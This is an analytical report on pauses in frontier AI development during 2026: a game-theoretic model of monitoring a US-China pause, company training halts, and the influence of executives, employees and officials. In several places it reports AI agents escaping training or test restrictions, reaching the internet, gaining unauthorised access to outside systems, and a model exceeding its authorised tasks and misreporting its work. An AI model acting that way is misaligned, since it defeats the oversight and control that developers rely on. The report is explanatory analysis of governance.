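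Gan asks how long a pause like this could last. His example is a 36-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with the follower six months behind. Capability stays fixed, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that begins later has more compute and needs less time to catch up. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to pass the leader's frozen capability level. It would need 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. The time available to discover a breach and respond therefore keeps shrinking, even though the visible gap does not change.

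To see when monitoring becomes too expensive, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. A country caught cheating in time also gets 1, because the other restarts its own programme. If *p* is the chance of detection in time, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*, so complying is at least as good when *p* is 32% or more.

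Reaching 32% within six months takes more monitoring than reaching it within 12, so monitoring costs more when there is less time. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, 1.5 pays for enough monitoring only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

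If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, deterrence is no longer needed because the pause will end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. In the main case, the agreement shortens to 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its programme. It extends to month 25.5 if both countries must do the same amount of safety research, because that makes cooperation more valuable.

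The time to respond shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on values for which Gan admits he has no evidence. If the follower had a fourteenth of the leader's compute, which is closer to the measured gap, the limit would come at month 8 instead of month 18.9. The game also assumes that racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If the risk were 80%, as in Gan's own simulation, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. An agreement would then hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

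How losing is defined also matters. Gan treats a country as beaten once a rival passes its frozen frontier. But in his simulation, a leader that ignored a breach and waited out all 36 months would still finish the takeoff first, because the follower would have nobody to learn from once it was ahead. Governments that cared only about who finished first would therefore have little to fear from a follower's cheating. A temporary lead could still be decisive, though, if it allowed a successful cyberattack.

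Gan's dates don't apply directly to Plan A, which pauses at a much higher level of capability and for five years. But his explanation suggests that any such plan should also stop both countries from adding chips during the pause, because those added chips are the only reason the time to respond shrinks. With that limit, a secret project in its third year would have no more compute than one in its first, and the follower would still need 12 months to catch up. Inspectors already counting chips could check the limit too, though both countries would have to give up part of an industry they consider vital to their power.

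## What happened when companies paused in 2026

Several American AI companies stopped or delayed part of their work in 2026, for between 11 days and at least six weeks. None of them seems to have lost much from pausing, and no rival visibly slowed down in response. The companies mostly attributed their decisions to the behaviour of their own models, and China came up mainly as a reason not to stop for long. But they all kept selling products and doing other research, so these pauses are a limited guide to what a long halt would do.

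### Policies that depend on rivals

Two of the companies had already written down how their rivals might affect their precautions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. However, OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective.

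Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to this clause. The clause could let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions should limit that risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, promises a delay in only two situations. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with comparable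 models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, which suggests that the company is getting close to that threshold, although METR used a later baseline. Even if Anthropic reached it, the promise about leads would rarely apply, however far behind China was, because the best American companies are so close together.

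Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one careful company can't make the whole industry safe. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one of its executives said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

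In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. One is that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's biological tests, for example, no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Another is that, according to RAND, no company can currently meet the strictest security standard for protecting a model's parameters. Both problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, so competition explains only part of the change.

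The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version and joined Anthropic after it made the old commitments, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific promises. People also disagree about what the company had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which companies would delay development "if needed" to have protections ready in time. The passage doesn't mention acting alone, but the commenter thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when rivals continue. The commenter seems right, since a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company.

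The companies then behaved more cautiously than either policy might suggest. OpenAI raised its requirements in August, and by the end of the year Anthropic had twice held back training without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

### The pauses

Between May and September 2026, AI agents at several companies got past the restrictions on their tests or training, and some gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Most of the decisions in this table followed from those incidents.

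| Company | What it stopped or delayed | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Security incident in July and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Incidents involving its own models |
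| Meta | A Muse model | Disclosed by mid-September | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet during training |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then cancelled | The model did not reliably stay within its authority |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

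OpenAI's August pause covered only one stage of training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During the pause, the company strengthened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. It put its largest run on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

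In this case a written policy probably did slow a company down. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, so its framework required strong safeguards during the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

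The September pause was broader but very short. After an agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The 11 days in the title of the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* appear to start on the day of the incident, so the wider pause must have been shorter.

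During its pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. They found several ways out, which OpenAI closed before resuming training. Outsiders have only partial evidence that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year but had not verified the company's fixes.

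The cancelled release is harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. GPT-6.1 Astra failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). These are safety problems, but they also make the product worse, since a business is unlikely to want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results.

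In response to its own summer incidents, Anthropic froze some training environments, suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Meta's delay is the least documented. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

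Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company wanted more time to protect the next model's parameters and improve its alignment. The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

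### How much the pauses slowed development

Epoch's index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points, two weeks is about half a point, and six weeks is 1.6 points. Even at the 29 points a year that METR found on Anthropic's own version of the index, six weeks is just over three points. Epoch's 90% range for a new record can be over six points wide, so nobody could detect any of these pauses in the index.

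The true losses are probably smaller than these figures because no company stopped everything. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers who find a better training method in December can use it in January, when the company may also have more chips. A six-week pause in pretraining could therefore delay the finished model by less than six weeks.

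Some of the permanent changes may delay companies as much as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If OpenAI monitored all its work this way, it could do only five-sixths as much with the same chips. That would be a one-time delay of a little under four weeks, by the Institute for Progress's rule that a doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. This is an upper estimate, because the monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's work.

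Dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving capability to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If they stay, Anthropic will have fewer people working on capability even after training resumes.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself has recommended 60 to 90 days. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so for two weeks they go without only the new model's improvements over it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would matter much more. METR learned of three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, and at that rate the newest model researchers could use would often be one or two generations old.

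### What rivals did in the same weeks

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident at OpenAI, according to Reuters. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, as 9to5Google reported. That autumn, the Chinese company Xiaomi also released MiMo-V2.6, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4.

OpenAI also released models during the pause. Its list of releases includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price, so customers who missed GPT-6.1 Astra got a cheaper alternative almost immediately.

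None of these releases shows whether a rival slowed down, because the companies must have trained the models before OpenAI paused. The amount of compute each rival used for training in late September would be useful evidence, but outsiders can't see it.

Several companies slowed some of their work within a few months of one another, but they don't appear to have done so because the others did. Anthropic froze training environments because of what its own models had done, and Meta cited its own safety concerns. Companies that face the same problem can pause at the same time without cooperating. In August, Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune, *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). A few weeks later, he told employees that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with competitors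 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

The competitors did not pause together that autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the month Anthropic was due to begin the training it had postponed. When Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. As UA.News describes it, the proposal concerned future systems and did not include a matching delay.

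### Whether the pausing companies lost anything

There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran normally during the September pause. That month, OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A company short of capacity can use chips that aren't training models to serve customers, although not every research cluster is suitable for this.

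OpenAI was already behind Anthropic in revenue before the pauses. In August, 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with over $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and that some investors were disappointed. Their disappointment gave OpenAI a reason not to pause. The figures only run to the end of June, so they don't measure how the pauses affected revenue.

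刘 also recounts a more sceptical theory from online commentators that a safety pause could be a flattering explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell a real safety pause from a failed run. But the theory fits the August pause poorly, because OpenAI described specific security work and restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the delay. Altman had also said that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

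OpenAI's position at the frontier changed only briefly. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and had no stronger model on sale for about 11 weeks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch's index. OpenAI then claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of multistep professional work at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The comparison is OpenAI's own and covers only one test. Still, OpenAI was clearly competing for the lead two months after shelving a model, and it had needed to build a replacement as well as pause.

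It is too early to make the same judgement about Anthropic. The company delayed its next model while Fable 5.2 was among the best available, which made waiting less risky. It has also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new ones, according to UNN. How much the pause weakens its competitive position will become clearer once rivals have released models that Anthropic might otherwise have matched.

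### Where China came in

OpenAI's accounts of its August pause describe security failures, stronger models and the work needed to make training safe. They mention neither China nor any American competitor. People at the company may still have discussed China, since a public statement on security might not mention it. But OpenAI evidently thought it could stop for two weeks despite Chinese progress.

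In November, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, Anthropic could lose its place to an American competitor well before a Chinese one caught up. A record on Epoch's index typically lasts about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could make a company miss roughly one turn in the lead but would use up only a small part of the American lead over China.

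China matters more to Amodei's argument against a complete halt. In a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons include the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Despite his concern about China, he delayed a model.

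### Contracts and shareholders

Companies also have financial reasons to keep any pause short. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of these commitments extend years ahead. The paper argues that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

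The contracts constrain a company more the longer it pauses. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had to pay the full $517 billion in equal amounts over five years, whether or not it used the chips. It would owe about $103 billion a year, or $12 billion every six weeks. Its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July, so even without a pause it would need much higher sales to cover these payments.

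A six-week delay would not endanger those sales, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or do safety research. A year without a better model might endanger them, because customers who want the best model would move to OpenAI or Google while Anthropic still had to make the payments. Anthropic could try to renegotiate or rent its chips to someone else, but if a competitor rented them, the industry would slow down less.

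Going public can make a pause harder, because new shareholders expect growth and can sell if they don't get it, but it also raises money that could pay for a pause. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. At the illustrative rate above, that would cover about nine months of compute bills with no revenue. The company announced its training delay 11 days later, so the claim that investors won't allow a slowdown is too strong, at least for a delay of a few weeks.

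Anthropic's share price is weak evidence either way because it fell below its initial $83 in the week before the announcement, so investors could not have been reacting to it. UNN says the waiting rule is only 14 days because investors demand fast releases. That is plausible, but researchers who lose access to their best tool would also object to a longer wait. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. The delay spares it some scrutiny from public shareholders, but private investors also expect a return.

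### From weeks to months

In 2026, companies stopped valuable work while their rivals continued, and OpenAI did so twice within three months. These pauses show that competition does not always prevent restraint. The companies could also restart quickly. OpenAI has not ruled out further temporary pauses, and each one gives its engineers practice in deciding what to shut down and how to restart it safely.

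The harder problems would appear only in a longer pause, because customers need time to change suppliers and engineers who want to work on the most advanced models won't usually resign over a fortnight's delay. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. No company suffered such losses in 2026, but none paused for long enough to test the warning. The calculation that one lab's near-total restraint would delay the frontier by only about two months is also untested, because no company gave up most of its capability research.

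Rivals had little chance to reciprocate either. OpenAI disclosed its August pause only after part of the work had resumed, and it announced the wider September halt about six days before ending it. Anthropic's delay was already under way when its rivals learned of it at the end of November. A competitor willing to slow down if others did would have needed earlier notice, an idea of how long the pause would last, and a way to check that it was real. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, competitors stop together only if they can observe each other stopping.

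Anthropic could provide a better test if it is still dissatisfied in January and extends its delay into the spring. Its competitors would then know about the pause and have time to respond. If OpenAI and Google postponed their own large training runs, one company's restraint would have spread. If they trained as planned and Anthropic began losing customers, its new shareholders would have a much stronger case for ending the delay.

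## What individuals have changed: employees, executives and heads of state

The pauses of 2026 were decisions by a handful of executives, who held back their own models for a few weeks. People with less power have had even less effect on the pace of AI. Open letters and resignations drew attention to its dangers but did not measurably delay any model. Lobbying and new rules on chips may each have moved Chinese developers forwards or back by up to about two months. A president could do far more, but Donald Trump has chosen not to slow American companies down.

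To judge what any of these people changed, we have to ask what would have happened without them. The answer is usually a guess based on who else wanted the same thing and what was already under way.

### Open letters

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging all AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

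No major lab announced a pause. For about a year nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4, probably because OpenAI's competitors needed that long to catch up and OpenAI wasn't ready to replace its own model. This slowdown could easily be mistaken for an effect of the letter. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

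Elon Musk also signed the letter, but in July 2023 he announced xAI, a new AI company, adding another competitor to the industry.

Another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called an essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The shared phrase suggests the letter may have helped spread the idea, but Amodei had other reasons to change his mind that summer, because AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems.

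### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He accused the labs of racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast him with Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's search for hidden flaws in its models' alignment. Hubinger stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

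Anthropic could replace one researcher, so Coxon's departure probably didn't delay its work much. He may have had more influence through publicity. Amodei published his essay only days later, but a company would normally need longer than that to decide to give outsiders permanent access to its work. Amodei had also asked for binding regulation in June. The resignation therefore probably didn't change his proposals, though it may have affected when he published them.

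It is also unclear whether Coxon or Hubinger did more to reduce the danger. An employee who stays can improve the tests and safeguards, but his work also helps the company keep developing AI. If he leaves, he can speak more freely but loses his influence over the next model.

### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

Employees have much more power when they act together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

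The evidence that the episode was a failed attempt to slow AI down is weak, though people often describe it that way. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the directors appointed, said they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision for OpenAI and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it.

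Shear's appointment could still have affected the pace of AI development, since it put an advocate of a drastic slowdown in charge of the leading AI company for a few days. Two months earlier he had said that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. But if the directors had held out, most of his staff would probably have gone to Microsoft, which had the chips and access to OpenAI's technology. The move might have delayed them by a few months, and they would then have carried on under Altman.

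OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to replace Altman as chief executive but couldn't make the employees work for his successor. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and they also stood to lose money because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. China played no visible part in the episode.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In June 2026 Amodei asked for more than he had earlier that year. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could bring about the other three sooner. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei thought stricter measures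 might become necessary but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

In his September essay, he went further and asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The news agency ANI summarised the essay's three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the second depends on its competitors, and the third also depends on foreign governments.

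Anthropic committed to the first step, promising evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. Amodei was less hopeful about the remaining steps. He accepted that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, and according to Rosenbacke and colleagues he considered the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

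His competitors were most willing to accept the step that would slow them down least. Evaluators can find problems and publish warnings, but nobody has promised them the power to stop a training run. Coordinating the pace is harder, both for commercial reasons and because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. By the end of November, no group of companies had paused together.

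The essay may still have made more information public. METR's October assessment of Anthropic drew on the company's internal data. An evaluator with such access could eventually tell one company whether another had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that competitors need this knowledge to stop together. We don't know whether METR would have received the data without the essay.

Amodei's views most clearly affected his own company, which in November delayed starting its next model although no incident had forced it to. A chief executive less worried about AI might well have started on time.

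Other executives were moving closer to Amodei's position. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might be unable to control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Wang had once told Congress that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he now wanted researchers to depart from the "default path", and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Amodei probably made it easier for other executives to say such things, but they were all reacting to the same models and incidents.

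### Huang and chip sales to China

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wanted to sell more chips to China. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* quotes an interview in which he argued that restricting sales strengthened Chinese competitors, and that anyone who cared about AI safety had to keep talking to China. Nvidia also had a large commercial interest. Customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of its revenue in the three months to late July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

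Observer credits Huang's lobbying with helping to reverse the Trump administration's own ban on chip sales in 2025. He probably made a difference, since he had direct access to Trump and few other executives could argue the case with the same authority. But some of Trump's advisers already wanted the world, including China, to run on American technology, and only the government could issue the licences. Without Huang, the administration might have allowed the sales later or permitted a weaker chip.

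Huang did not get everything he wanted. He considered the restrictions a mistake that was "hard to unwind", and said only that he had done his best. After Trump approved the H200, it remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. His account need not contradict Nvidia's revenue figures, which can include other products and chips for Chinese-owned data centres abroad.

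The chip sales that Huang helped to reopen probably had a modest effect on Chinese AI. Legally imported chips make up about a third of China's computing power, and by the Institute for Progress's rule of thumb, losing all of them would put China about two months further behind. The reopened sales account for only some of those chips, so their effect must be smaller. Because China is behind, the sales could also shorten its lag without making the best American models improve any faster.

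### Chip policy without Huang

Huang's resignation amid a scandal on 12 November 2026 was an unplanned test of his influence. In *Jensen out*, Fried, Mills and Curi (2026) thought the shock to the industry was greater than the one after Altman's dismissal. Over the next week, American chip policy continued without the most influential business opponent of restrictions.

Four days after his resignation, the Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts that limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips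 would reach the limit, according to the company's published specifications. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre if the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

Huang's resignation probably did no more than bring forward a rule that was already coming. Four days is too short a time to write a rule this complex, the National Law Review calls it "long-awaited", and the House had already passed a bill with a similar aim. The scandal also drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, so officials may have acted that week because the loophole was in the news. Nvidia says it investigated earlier allegations and found no evidence of diversion.

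The policy he had lobbied for also survived his departure. Chinese companies could still buy the H200 under licence, so by then the policy no longer depended on Huang.

Officials seem to have influenced the new rule more than any executive did. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The department's export bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips. The rule might have come later or been weaker with someone else at the Treasury. By the same rule of thumb, even ending rented computing completely would set Chinese labs back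 by only about two months.

### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

Trump has more power over American frontier AI development than anyone else in this section, and he has mostly declined to use that power to slow it. In September 2026 he answered Amodei's proposal by stressing the need to stay ahead of China. He was still opposed in November, when he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States rejected "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the administration's preferred word for AI. VOA also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" and saying that people had to watch it and be careful.

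Between those two statements, on 29 September, Trump signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The terms do not limit how fast the companies train models or how many chips Nvidia sells to the others.

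The Accord resembles the first of Amodei's steps but leaves out the second. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the Accord probably changed less for them than for companies that hadn't. It may also have reduced the pressure on Congress to pass a law, because politicians could point to an existing agreement. If so, Trump's signature delayed a stronger rule, but nobody can know what Congress would otherwise have passed.

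The effect of his refusal depends on who might have been president instead. Joe Biden also saw AI as a contest with China, and his order on AI did not limit the pace of development, so a president with Biden's policies would probably not have slowed the frontier much in 2025. After the incidents of summer 2026, with several executives asking for a slower pace, a more worried president might have done much more. But a lasting limit would have required Congress, and the Republican speaker of the House had already ruled out a moratorium.

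### The dialogue with China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent had focused on the channel in the preparatory talks. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, ruled out anything more ambitious, saying such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

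Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would aim to share methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Sharing tests could help each government judge the other's claims about safety. But neither government could learn from the tests or the incident channel how fast a lab in the other country was training its next model.

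Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a regional economic summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. China's government promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, and the American government had not yet published its own. Xinhua and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, so their reports show how Beijing wanted people to understand the meeting.

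The most specific result came from Bessent the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying that people "should always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes, and that they must be involved before any "major military operation". The second description is much less restrictive. Neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

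None of this limits the pace of AI development, and it might have happened under other leaders. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. After the events of summer 2026, almost any American government would have had reason to want a way to warn Beijing about an out-of-control AI system. Trump and Bessent can fairly claim credit for the details of the September agreement and for reaching it during a dispute over chips.

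Observers disagree about how much the two presidents' personal relationship matters. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further chip controls. Xi seems to agree, since he broke decades of precedent to welcome Trump at the airport. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought that no summit would change America's basic decision to compete with China. The chip rule supports Zhu, because Washington released it on the day Trump left for Asia. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft it, also sat beside Trump at the meeting. But Trump left the H200 licences in place, although he could have cancelled them too.

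### Whether anybody is in a position to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* that individuals fail to slow AI because institutions are arranged so that "no one is positioned to say no". Companies build the systems and decide when to release them. Outside evaluators can warn but not stop anything, investors have put their money behind rapid development, and governments have no authority beyond their borders.

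They use "control" to mean that an identifiable person can notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to help, and will answer for failing to do so. They ask every AI company to publish the names of the people who hold these powers. They also ask companies to report how long each model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. Publishing this information would not directly slow anyone down. At a later stage, outside supervisors could stop training runs and releases, but only once a certain number of companies had agreed to the same terms. That condition addresses the problem Hassabis and Amodei described in January, when each was willing to pause only if competitors did too.

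The argument is strongest for employees and evaluators. Coxon could resign but couldn't stop a training run, and neither will the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit be able to stop one. The paper is also right that people may notice a danger too late. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. Clear authority to stop the agents would not have helped much in those two months, because nobody knew there was good reason to use it.

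The 2023 episode at OpenAI is harder to fit into the argument. The directors had the authority to dismiss their chief executive and used it, but their decision lasted only five days. Naming the person who can stop a project does little good if everyone else can take the project elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that a company could escape a contract by restructuring or moving its work abroad, and conclude that lasting control will require a law.

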